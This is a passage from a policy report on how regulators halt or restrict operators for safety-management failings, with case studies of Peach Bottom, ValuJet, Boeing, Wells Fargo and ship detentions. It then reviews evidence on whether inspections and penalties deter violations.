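The order had no fixed end date. To fly again, ValuJet had to convince the FAA that it had corrected the deficiencies, could control the contractors who maintained its aircraft, and was qualified to hold a certificate. The FAA returned the certificate on 29 August. ValuJet still needed approval from the Department of Transportation, which judges whether an airline is fit to operate, including whether its managers are competent and whether it is willing to obey the rules. The department gave its approval in late September, and ValuJet resumed flights on 30 September with a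 small part of its former fleet, after about 15 weeks on the ground. The following year it merged with a smaller airline and took that airline's name, AirTran.

Most of the deficiencies were in management, and both the halt and the conditions for restarting were meant to correct them. The airline restarted with a few aircraft, which let officials see how it managed them before it grew.

The case is weaker evidence that the FAA can ground an airline for management failings alone. Inspectors had doubts about particular aircraft as well as about the people running the airline, and 110 people had just died. The FAA already had many of the same concerns in February but did not ground ValuJet then. Because ValuJet agreed to a consent order, no judge decided whether the findings justified the halt. ValuJet could have contested an emergency order and had a decision within 60 days, but its passengers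 might not have come back while the dispute was in the news.

### Certificate actions and SMS failings

There is no well-known case in which the FAA suspended or revoked a certificate mainly for failing to comply with Part 5. There may be obscure cases, since a company can settle or surrender its certificate before the charges attract attention. ValuJet's grounding does not count because it came almost 19 years before the first SMS rule.

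More recently, the FAA issued an emergency order revoking the certificate of StarFlite, a charter operator, in a case that involved management. The FAA alleged that between November 2019 and November 2024 StarFlite's managers recorded flight checks that had never happened in the training records of at least 10 pilots, including the chief pilot, according to Halldale's *FAA Revokes Operator Certificate After Systematic Falsification of Pilot Training Records*. StarFlite made at least 170 flights with pilots who did not meet the requirements. The FAA also found that the company lacked qualified managers to ensure safe operation.

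The finding about managers resembles an SMS failing, but the FAA did not need Part 5 to make it. Its certification rules have long required charter companies to employ qualified people in key posts, such as director of operations and chief pilot, and existing charter companies do not have to comply with Part 5 until 2027. The falsified records were a much simpler ground for revocation, because they were deliberate and the FAA only had to establish whether each recorded check had taken place.

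Even after 2027, FAA lawyers will probably prefer to rely on older rules on training, maintenance or record-keeping. An operator with a bad enough SMS is likely to have broken some of these too, and such violations are easier to prove than a poorly reasoned risk assessment. Part 5 may then appear as a supporting charge. The absence of a case resting mainly on Part 5 therefore does not show that the FAA lacks the power to bring one, but it does mean that nobody can yet say how much evidence the NTSB would demand.

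## Stopping or limiting an operator for management failings alone

Regulators have occasionally stopped or limited operators mainly because they were badly managed. The clearest example of a full halt is Peach Bottom, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept it shut for two years from March 1987 because control-room staff slept on duty and their managers tolerated it. Japan's nuclear regulator barred a power company from loading fuel because of poor security, and port inspectors hold ships in harbour when safety management on board has broken down. The FAA and the Federal Reserve have each let one company keep operating but stopped it from growing.

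### Peach Bottom, 1987 to 1989

Philadelphia Electric Company operated two reactors at Peach Bottom, Units 2 and 3. On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later the NRC ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours and to keep Unit 2, which was already down for refuelling, shut.

NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that one or more of the control-room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or neglected their duties over at least the previous five months, particularly on the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift. It adds that managers, up to the highest level at the plant, either knew and condoned it or should have known and stopped it. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that on at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible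 for running the plant were asleep at once.

None of these findings concerned broken equipment. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) lists nine issues behind the shutdown, including the operators' conduct, their supervisors' tolerance of it, a quality-assurance programme that missed it, and poor communication between departments. The NRC issued the order because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. It did not have to show that a reactor was close to an accident.

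NRC inspectors had seen one sign of the problem in June 1985, when an operator sat at a reactor control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. He said he had been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. Gutierrez's *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987), a memo by the NRC's regional lawyer, reports a third-hand claim that an operator twice had to wake an NRC inspector.

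The company had ignored several warnings. Thomas Murley, the NRC's director of reactor regulation, listed four fines in testimony from February 1988 (in the same file as Gutierrez's memo). Three, in 1983 and 1984, were for violations that resulted from staff errors, and the fourth, in June 1986, was for $200,000. That month the NRC also reported that managers were not improving the plant's operations, and wrote to the company's chief executive about the staff's complacency.

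The NRC kept the reactors shut until the company had changed how it managed them. A Seveso inspector who doubts that procedural failings can justify closure might reply that sleeping operators are a physical danger. Control-room staff are themselves a safeguard, so a sleeping shift is more like a disabled alarm than a missing document. But the NRC could have dealt with that danger by removing the operators and requiring alert replacements.

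The NRC considered revoking the operators' licences but decided against it, partly because the operators had been candid and had completed retraining, and partly because managers bore much of the responsibility for the climate in which the operators worked. In August 1988 it proposed fining the company $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*.

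### How Peach Bottom restarted

Before asking to restart either reactor, the company had to give the NRC a detailed plan showing that it would operate safely and follow the rules. The company submitted a plan in August 1987. NRC staff set the plan aside in October because it did not explain why the company had been unable to find its own problems and did not connect the proposed changes to the causes.

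In a new two-part plan, the company traced the problems to poor leadership at the plant, delays in training new operators, a station culture that had not adapted to the stricter rules that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and corporate managers who were slow to see how serious the problems had become. In January 1988 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body, reported on the restart to the company's board. The chairman and the president retired in March, and the company revised the plan again under their successor. The NRC accepted it in October 1988, almost 19 months after the shutdown.

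A memo on an NRC commissioner's visit in March 1989, filed with Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988), describes what had changed by then. About half of the new managers came from outside the company. Managers now promoted staff on performance rather than seniority, and a senior licensed employee with a degree supervised each shift. The company also replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones.

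A panel of regional and headquarters NRC officials reviewed the plan, the agency's staff held public meetings near the plant, and a team inspected the site in February 1989. The inspectors saw no significant obstacle to restarting, but they expected employees' attitudes to take longer to change and worried that the company was concentrating on its operators at the expense of other work. The visiting commissioner was concerned that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months.

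The commissioners voted 3-0 on 17 April 1989 to authorise the restart once the company had completed the remaining steps, according to Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1989), a memo by the NRC's secretary. In a letter of 26 April, *Modification of Requirements of Order* (NRC, 1989), the regional administrator let Unit 2 run at up to 35% of full power. The company still had to show that its corrections worked in an operating plant before the NRC would release it from the order.

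The staged restart let the NRC watch the new managers run the plant. The agency had planned to inspect around the clock as the company raised power, and to set points beyond which the company needed permission to go higher. Unit 3 took longer, and an NRC team was still assessing whether it was ready in November 1989 (NRC, *Combined Inspection 50-277/89-82; 50-278/89-82*, 1990).

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, about 200 times the fine, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power. NRC staff expected this expense to deter the rest of the industry, and they added the fine to strengthen the deterrent. The order was therefore remedial in its terms but also a severe punishment in practice.

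The NRC had also told the company to reduce its backlog of maintenance repairs, which GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* found was larger than the company had thought. The company used the two years to improve the control panels and replace piping in Unit 3 as well, so the shutdown lasted somewhat longer than the management changes alone would have required.

Peach Bottom was an extreme case but not the only one. In July 1988 the NRC listed seven reactors at four sites that would stay shut until their operators had established and implemented adequate programmes. Some of those plants also had serious technical problems.

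A later incident suggests how much the managers' tolerance mattered. In February 2008 the NRC gave Peach Bottom, by then under a different owner, a low-level finding for inattentive security officers, but did not shut the reactors or fine anyone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* attributes the difference to the fact that the 1987 managers knew of a deliberate practice. That is probably part of the reason, though a sleeping guard also threatens a reactor less directly than a sleeping operator does.

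### Unacceptable performance and restart oversight

When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, it had no written criteria for reopening a plant. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, recommended some, and later reported that the guidelines the NRC adopted in March 1990 included all of its points. The NRC now has written rules for deciding whether to stop a plant and whether to let it restart.

Inspectors rate each significant finding green, white, yellow or red, in ascending order of seriousness. The NRC uses these ratings, together with performance data from the operators, to place each reactor in one of five columns. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) defines the fifth column, "unacceptable performance", as the agency lacking reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect public health and safety. The NRC must then order the reactor to shut down.

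The manual gives three examples. In one, the operator has committed several serious violations. In another, the NRC has lost confidence that the operator can keep the plant within its design limits, perhaps because the operator has lost track of modifications or of the design itself. In the remaining one, management controls have shown a pattern of failing to stop earlier significant problems from recurring. This example doesn't require an equipment fault, although the earlier problems may well have involved equipment.

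Officials normally expect a plant to have entered the fourth column and undergone a large inspection before they consider moving it to the fifth, but they can skip these steps or order a shutdown while the plant is in the fourth column. No reactor appears to have entered the fifth column since the scheme began in 2000, so nobody knows how readily the NRC would use it for a management failing.

The NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023) sets out how a plant returns to operation. The regional administrator appoints a panel, chaired by a senior regional official, with a vice chair normally from headquarters. The panel writes a restart checklist that lists each problem with its cause, the operator's correction and the inspection that will verify the correction. If inspectors discover a new problem during the shutdown and rate it above green, the panel can add it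 to the checklist.

The panel also reviews an outside evaluation of the operator's safety culture, carries out its own if necessary, and checks that the equipment is ready. It checks whether the operator is taking money from its other reactors to fix the closed one. When the work is done, it recommends in writing whether the plant is safe to restart. The regional administrator decides, but two senior officials must support the decision. If there is a formal order, the commissioners or the agency's top official may also have to approve.

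After the restart, the panel usually stays in place for three to six months, or longer if the operator has not kept its promises, before the plant returns to normal supervision.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2021 to 2023

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, is the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011. In 2017 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) cleared two of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's seven reactors to restart, but TEPCO had not restarted either when the NRA learned of security failings at the plant.

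An employee at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card, and intruder detection equipment had broken down without being adequately replaced. In March 2021 the NRA provisionally rated the lapses "red", the most serious of its four levels. World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* explains that in April the regulator prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until additional inspections had confirmed improvements. The ban prevented TEPCO from starting a reactor because it could not load the fuel.

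The technical fault was in the security equipment, not the reactors, and the broken detectors could have been repaired long before the order ended. The NRA lifted the order on 27 December 2023, after two years and eight months. By then it had inspected the plant and questioned TEPCO's president, according to Nordot's *Regulators lift operation ban on TEPCO nuclear plant in Niigata Pref*.

According to DW's *Japan allows world's biggest nuclear plant to restart* (2023), the plant had been offline since 2012, so the order was less drastic than the one at Peach Bottom. It took no electricity off the grid and did not immediately leave TEPCO worse off, though it prolonged the company's need for more expensive power.

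*Operational Ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Lifted* (2023), by CNIC, a Japanese group opposed to nuclear power, questioned whether the NRA was qualified to decide on lifting the order. The plant could not reopen as soon as the order was lifted, because TEPCO still needed local consent. The American Nuclear Society's *Japan set to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* (2025) reports that the governor of Niigata gave his approval almost two years later, in November 2025.

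### Ships under the ISM Code

Shipping is the only industry in which operations are routinely halted for poor safety management. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which the International Maritime Organization adopted in 1993, requires a safety management system from companies that run passenger ships, or cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, on international voyages. The country where a ship is registered, called its flag state, certifies compliance or has a private inspection body do it. The company receives a Document of Compliance, which lasts up to five years subject to annual checks, and each ship receives a Safety Management Certificate.

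Inspectors in a foreign port can detain a ship whose safety management is failing. They may have only a few hours on board and cannot audit a head office in another country, so they judge the management by what they find on the ship. Suppose the emergency fire pump will not start, a lifeboat is stuck, and the crew cannot explain what to do in a fire. Each problem needs its own correction, but together they suggest that the procedures for maintenance and training are not working. The inspectors can then record the safety management system itself as a reason for the detention. In ports covered by the Paris memorandum, an inspection agreement among European countries and Canada, they can require the flag state to audit the ship's safety management before it sails.

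Detentions usually last days and almost always involve a technical fault as well. Each applies to one ship, and the audit before departure can show that the crew now has a working procedure, but not that the company will support it on the next voyage.

The flag state can go further and withdraw the company's Document of Compliance. The Code calls for this when there is evidence of a major non-conformity, which includes a failure to implement one of the Code's requirements effectively and systematically, even without a physical defect. The ships that depend on the document should then lose their certificates too, so a finding about the company's head office can stop its entire fleet.

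An owner can get around a withdrawal by handing its ships to another management company. The new managers can obtain interim certificates and sail while they set up their system. This may be a good result if the old managers were the problem, although the crews and worn equipment stay the same. A weakness of the scheme is that flag states earn fees from the ships they register, and the private bodies that do much of the auditing take payment from the companies they audit.

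### The cap on Boeing 737 MAX production

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and nobody had made the record that would have prompted a check when they closed it. In its final report, the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and oversee factory staff, and also criticised the FAA's supervision.

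The FAA dealt with the aircraft and the company separately. It grounded 171 aircraft on 6 January, and on 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that allowed each one to fly again once it had passed. That same day the FAA told Boeing that it would not allow any expansion of MAX production, and it limited the company to 38 aircraft a month, with no end date.

An FAA audit then found failures in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing processes and handled parts. At the FAA's request, Boeing produced an improvement plan in May 2024. The two agreed to track measures such as the hours workers spent redoing faulty work on each aircraft and shortages of parts from suppliers. FAA inspectors in the factories checked the results. In October 2025, after about 21 months, the FAA let Boeing build 42 aircraft a month.

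The cap let Boeing keep supplying airlines while it corrected its management, and the FAA could observe the corrections in a working factory. For much of that time, the cap limited Boeing's plans more than its output. Slower work on the line and a strike held deliveries of the 737 family to about 265 aircraft in 2024, or 22 a month. It is therefore hard to know how much the cap contributed to any improvement, compared with the inspections, the public attention and Boeing's own wish to avoid another accident.

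### The cap on Wells Fargo's assets

Banks must have a system for finding and controlling risks, comparable to an SMS. Wells Fargo's had failed badly. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banking groups, announced a consent order that barred the company from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion.

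The Federal Reserve concluded that Wells Fargo had pursued growth without managing the risks and that its board had not overseen the company properly. There was no technical fault or shortage of capital, but the management failings had already harmed customers.

Wells Fargo could continue all its existing business under the cap, and could expand one activity if it shrank another. To remove the limit, it had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out, and pass an independent review. The Federal Reserve expected the first review by the end of September 2018. It lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, when it announced that the bank had met the conditions.

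Unlike a shutdown, a cap on growth costs a company little at first and more every year. JPMorgan Chase, a competitor, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to more than $4 trillion while Wells Fargo's assets stayed about the same. This gave Wells Fargo a growing reason to comply, though evidently not a strong enough one to make it comply quickly. Limits can also affect a company's customers. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve excluded certain emergency loans from the cap so that Wells Fargo could lend more to small businesses during the pandemic.

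### What the cases share

| Case | Technical fault as well? | What the operator could not do | Duration | Who verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | None in the findings | Run either reactor | 25 months, then limited power | NRC |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | In security equipment only | Move or load fuel | 32 months | NRA |
| Ship detention | Almost always | Sail that ship | Usually days | Port inspectors and flag state |
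| Boeing | Missing bolts | Build more than 38 MAX aircraft a month | 21 months to the first increase | FAA |
| Wells Fargo | Does not apply | Grow beyond its 2017 size | 88 months | Federal Reserve, after an outside review |

Every regulator in the table had continuing authority over the operator, through a licence, a certificate or supervision, and, unlike OSHA, none had to persuade a court first. The regulators also had concrete failings to cite, such as sleeping staff, a borrowed identity card or false accounts. None halted an operator just because its risk assessments were badly reasoned. This is consistent with the Seveso authorities' doubts about closing a plant for procedural failings. The table offers little evidence about how such a case would fare on appeal; Wells Fargo and ValuJet both consented to their orders.

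None of the restrictions had a fixed end date. At Peach Bottom, Boeing and Wells Fargo, the operator had to produce a plan that the regulator accepted, and then show that it had carried the plan out. The NRC also judged the results while Peach Bottom ran at reduced power, and the FAA did so while Boeing produced aircraft at a limited rate.

Apart from ship detentions, the shortest of these corrections took 21 months, whereas the grounded MAX 9s began flying again within weeks. An authority that stops an operator for bad management should therefore expect a long halt, and the expense is a reason to look for a narrower measure. Regulators limited two companies without halting them, Boeing and Wells Fargo, whose customers would have had the most trouble finding a replacement. Peach Bottom's owners could buy electricity elsewhere, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was already producing none.

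## Whether sanctions make operators safer

Workplaces usually have fewer injuries after government inspections, and the drop seems larger when an inspection ends in a fine or an order. However, the best studies count ordinary injuries such as cuts, falls and strains. Nobody has directly measured whether fines, suspensions or prohibition orders prevent explosions and other major accidents.

### Four ways a sanction can work

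A sanction can deter the operator that receives it from offending again and deter other operators that hear about it. It can also force the sanctioned operator to correct the fault. If it stops the activity, it removes the hazard until the activity resumes.

| Sanction | Deters this operator | Deters others | Forces a correction | Removes the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | If it is large enough | If they hear of it | No | No |
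| Order to correct | Slightly | Slightly | If someone checks | Once the operator complies |
| Suspension for a fixed number of days | Yes | If they hear of it | No | For those days |
| Halt until the operator corrects the fault | Yes | If they hear of it | Yes | Mostly, while it lasts |
| Cap on growth | More as time passes | If they hear of it | Yes, if the operator must correct the fault to end it | Only what growth would have added |

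Removing the hazard temporarily brings little benefit unless the risk is high, as the earlier comparison of accident risk with the cost of a shutdown showed. A shutdown also leaves some of the hazard in place, because the tanks may still be full, and restarting can be dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened while workers were restarting a unit.

A long halt for a management failing therefore has to justify itself mainly through the correction it produces and the offences it deters.

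### When breaking a rule pays

A company that cares only about money will break a safety rule if it gains more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If a company can save $50 million by not replacing an old relief system, and the authority has a 20% chance of finding out, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter it. The roughly $85 million that BP agreed to pay over Texas City would be enough only if the chance of detection were above about 59%. At a 20% chance of detection, OSHA's maximum fine for one willful violation deters only violations that save less than about $33,000.

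The penalty in this calculation includes everything the company loses by being caught. The Peach Bottom shutdown cost its owner about 200 times as much as the fine, so a shutdown can impose a loss larger than any fine the law allows. The company's own losses from an accident also offset what it saves by keeping the old relief system, so a well-informed company might replace the system even without a regulator.

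The economist Gary Becker set out this approach in 1968. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) uses it to calculate the chance of detection that a regulator needs, which is the company's gain from breaking the rules divided by the penalty. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the chance needed. However, the paper concludes that severe penalties deter only if the regulator is committed to gathering information. An agency that doubled its fines and then inspected half as often would deter the company no more than before.

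Limited liability is one reason the condition can fail. If a company is worth $100 million, a larger fine only bankrupts it, so at a 20% chance of detection it can expect to lose at most $20 million. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models the same problem for liability under commercial contracts. The sum recovered has to equal the loss divided by the chance of proving fault, but solvency and the law limit that sum. One remedy is to make fault easier to prove. Similarly, for the $100 million company to expect a loss of more than $50 million, the authority would have to raise the chance of detection above 50%.

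The authority also has to prove the violations it detects. If it could prove only half of them, the penalty in the first example would have to exceed $500 million. Management failings are often the hardest to prove, so deterring them requires larger penalties or better evidence.

A fine on a company may not affect the person who made the unsafe decision. A plant manager might earn a bonus by postponing maintenance and have another job by the time the company pays the fine four years later. Shareholders could in theory penalise the manager, but they may not know who made the decision. The FAA can affect such managers more directly, because it can refuse a certificate to a company that hires the managers of a failed one.

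The condition also assumes that somebody weighed the choice. The manager who ran the reactor hotter may not have thought about the relief valve. A larger fine would make such a manager more careful in general, but an inspector who explained the rule might do as much good at much lower cost.

### Injuries after inspections

Comparing inspected workplaces with others can be misleading. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Injury rates also usually fall after a bad year, even without an inspection. Selecting workplaces for inspection at random avoids both problems.

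Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. It counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers keep better logs. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries a year, and their compensation costs were 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

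The firms in the sample had only one site each and averaged 34 employees. Levine told Congress in 2012 that the method did not measure how the threat of an inspection affects workplaces that are never inspected. The method also could not separate the effect of a fine from that of the inspector's advice, since an inspection can bring both.

The same researchers then studied federal OSHA, which had used a lottery to decide which of the most dangerous workplaces to inspect. The sample covered 13,251 establishments from 2001 to 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, and an actual inspection reduced them by 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

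The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. Part of the gap probably arises because OSHA also inspected some of the comparison group. By the fourth year after the lottery year, it had inspected 78% of the establishments it had chosen and 28% of those it had not, according to the paper's online appendix. The 4% figure does not adjust for this. However, the researchers committed to the method behind that figure before they saw the results. Inspections probably reduce serious injuries by between 4% and 9%, though the true effect may be smaller.

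By the 2023 estimate, OSHA could also have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had sent its inspectors where they would prevent the most. Sending them where it expected the most injuries would have been nearly as effective.

### Whether the penalty matters

Emile Tompa led a review of research from 1990 to 2013 on how governments enforce workplace safety. According to the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research organisation where he worked, the review found strong evidence that inspections with citations and penalties reduce injuries. The evidence on inspections without penalties was weaker and pointed to no effect. The institute also reports that the chance of an inspection alone was found to be less effective than an inspection that ends in a citation or penalty.

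This fits the deterrence condition, but it could also arise because inspectors fine employers when they find faults, and those employers have more room to improve. An inspection that ends without a penalty may have no effect because there was nothing to correct. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to fine some offenders at random and let others off, which few legal systems would allow.

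In *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) combined 12 studies and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than others, with a margin of error from 3% to 43%. The two newest studies found a reduction of only 11%. Nearly all the variation between the studies came from real differences in what they examined, not from chance, so the 25% does not describe the effect of any particular regulator.

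Schubert and colleagues also report that enforcement became more effective with high penalties but not with low ones, and that inspections with orders worked better than those without. They warn against generalising, because some firms correct their faults after a letter and never need an order. One study in their review found that, after inspections, repeat violations became more common at firms with up to 20 employees and less common at firms with 250 or more.

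*Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) linked surprise OSHA inspections to confidential census data on individual plants. High fines reduced employment and made a plant more likely to close, whereas low fines raised employment and made closure less likely. Closing a plant ends injuries there, but it doesn't reduce the overall hazard if customers switch to an equally dangerous competitor.

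### Effects on other firms

From 2009, OSHA's policy was to issue a press release when a workplace's penalties reached $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that the local newspaper is more likely to hear about the first. Any difference in how neighbouring workplaces behave afterwards should therefore come from the publicity.

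After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, it found 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within about three miles. By comparison, an ordinary OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), an article about Johnson's study. The effect of a press release weakened with distance but was still detectable up to 50 kilometres away, according to slides that Johnson presented in 2022. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Those would cost about $714,000 at the $3,400 or so that an inspection cost in the federal lottery programme.

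After a press release, employers complied more and had fewer injuries where unions were strong, but did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand changes. The effect might not carry over to an industry whose hazards mostly threaten outsiders or whose staff have little bargaining power.

Inspections that attract no attention seem to improve safety at other firms much less. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, used the federal inspection lottery to study workplaces that OSHA had not inspected. One extra inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries over four years by 2.2% at the same company's other sites, and by 7.7% at those in the same OSHA region. They detected no effect on other companies nearby, perhaps because those companies never heard about the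 inspection.

A company may also improve only where it expects further inspections. One study in the 2026 review found that after companies were caught breaking the rules in one US state, they had fewer violations there but more in other states. This finding supports the FAA's rule that an inspector who finds a systemic failing must alert the officials who oversee the company's other businesses.

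### Why injury data say little about major accidents

Major accidents are so rare that a study of whether sanctions prevent them would need an impractical amount of data. Suppose researchers could assign 1,000 plants to strict enforcement and 1,000 to lax enforcement, and strict enforcement halved each plant's yearly disaster risk of 1 in 10,000. After ten years they could expect about one disaster in the lax group and half a disaster in the strict group. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, they would need nearly 50 disasters in the lax group, which would take almost 500 years.

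Ordinary injuries are common enough to count, but they often have different causes from major accidents. A guardrail prevents falls but does not fix an undersized relief valve. After the Texas City refinery explosion, an independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries' processes were safe. An inspector who spends the day checking ladders could therefore reduce injuries without making an explosion less likely.

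Even the injury counts are incomplete. Michaels, a former head of OSHA, told Congress that figures for deaths at work are considered reasonably accurate, but those for other injuries are widely recognised not to be. Because deaths are rarer, the death figures are less useful for judging a single plant or policy.

The studies are still relevant because they show that managers respond to inspections and penalties. There is no obvious reason why managers would improve ladder safety but ignore relief valves if inspectors checked both. Small chemical leaks or safety valve openings would be better measures than injuries because they share many causes with explosions and happen much more often.

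### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should arrange its sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up if the operator does not cooperate, and moves back down when the operator cooperates.

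Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) argues that firms have mixed motives. A regulator that begins with punishment may antagonise firms that would have complied willingly, and it spends money on cases that a conversation could have settled. If it only ever persuades, firms that want to cheat will do so. A regulator that can escalate gets most firms to cooperate at little expense, because they know that harsher sanctions can follow. The FAA's Compliance Program and the Belgian treatment of prohibition as a last resort follow similar reasoning.

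Escalating penalties can also achieve more than flat fines that add up to the same amount. Suppose inspectors find a leak at a plant and will return in a year, and the repair costs $3 million. If the fine is $2 million each time, the plant pays twice and never repairs the leak, because the repair costs more than the second fine. If the regulator instead issues a warning first and threatens a $4 million fine if the leak is still there a year later, the plant repairs the leak and pays no fine. A flat fine would have to exceed $3 million to get the leak repaired, and the plant would still pay it once.

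*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how escalating enforcement affects fines and pollution. US environmental regulators designate some plants as high-priority violators, which then face closer scrutiny and higher fines if they do not resolve their violations. The study used data on plants to model when they invest in pollution controls. In the model, without escalation, total fines would have to rise by 519% to hold pollution damage constant, and damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. These figures come from simulations rather than an experiment, so their accuracy depends on how well the model describes the plants' decisions. Still, this is the closest evidence on the enforcement pyramid, and it concerns heavy industrial plants.

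The regulator must be willing to use the most severe sanctions in the pyramid. Closing a refinery may cut off a region's fuel and put thousands of people out of work, so operators know that the authority will hesitate to do it. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that an agency whose only sanction is drastic will find it politically impossible to use in most cases. Suppose a shutdown would cost an operator $500 million, but the authority would order one in only 2% of the cases it detects. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $2 million, which does not deter an operator that stands to save $5 million by not complying.

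Smaller halts can make the threat believable again. If closing one unit would cost the operator $60 million, and the authority would close it in half of the cases it detects, the expected loss would be $6 million. That is more than the $5 million saving, so the smaller sanction would deter the operator where the larger one had not. The Seveso power to close part of a site and the FAA's cap on Boeing's production are sanctions of this kind. They also hurt customers less, so an authority is more likely to use them.

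The rarity of Seveso prohibitions could therefore mean either that operators believe the threat and comply or that they do not believe it. The Dutch companies that stopped their own plants when the authority announced a prohibition evidently believed the threat.

Graduated sanctions have weaknesses too. An operator that knows it will get a warning first can safely wait for it before acting, as the plant with the leak did. This matters far more when the first offence could kill hundreds of people than when it is a small leak. HSE's model therefore lets an inspector skip the lower steps when there is a risk of serious injury. An operator may also come to accept a mild restriction as a normal part of doing business. Wells Fargo took more than seven years to get its cap lifted.

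### What punishment does to reporting

Authorities learn about many failings from the operators themselves, and an operator that fears punishment has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a company discovers its own violation, which carries a $250 million penalty, and the authority has a 20% chance of finding it unaided. By the deterrence condition, staying silent has an expected cost of $50 million. Unless reporting cuts the penalty by at least 80%, staying silent is cheaper, even before counting the cost of the repair.

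A regulator could waive the penalty for companies that report their own violations. But a company might postpone maintenance, keep the savings and report itself just before an inspection. The FAA limits this by requiring companies to disclose violations promptly and correct them.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and, in most cases, immunity when they reported incidents. Naviair, the company that runs air traffic control there, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so immunity was not the only cause. These reports came from individual employees, and a company deciding whether to disclose a management failing might respond differently to immunity. More reports can help controllers and managers correct problems they would otherwise not hear about, but do not in themselves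 make flights safer.

Punishing operators for concealing a safety failing has the opposite effect on reporting from punishing the failing itself. In the late 1980s OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. According to Levine, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the plants are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous. If the fines caused the increase, they also changed reporting at many plants that OSHA had not fined.

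Johnson and colleagues discuss how inspections could raise or lower the number of injuries that employers report. An employer cited for poor records may start to record more injuries, which would make the inspection look harmful. Another may record fewer in the hope of avoiding the next visit, which would make the inspection look effective even if safety had not improved. The researchers could not observe the size of either effect. They concentrated on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which employers report more reliably, and repeated the analysis without employers that OSHA had ever cited for poor records.

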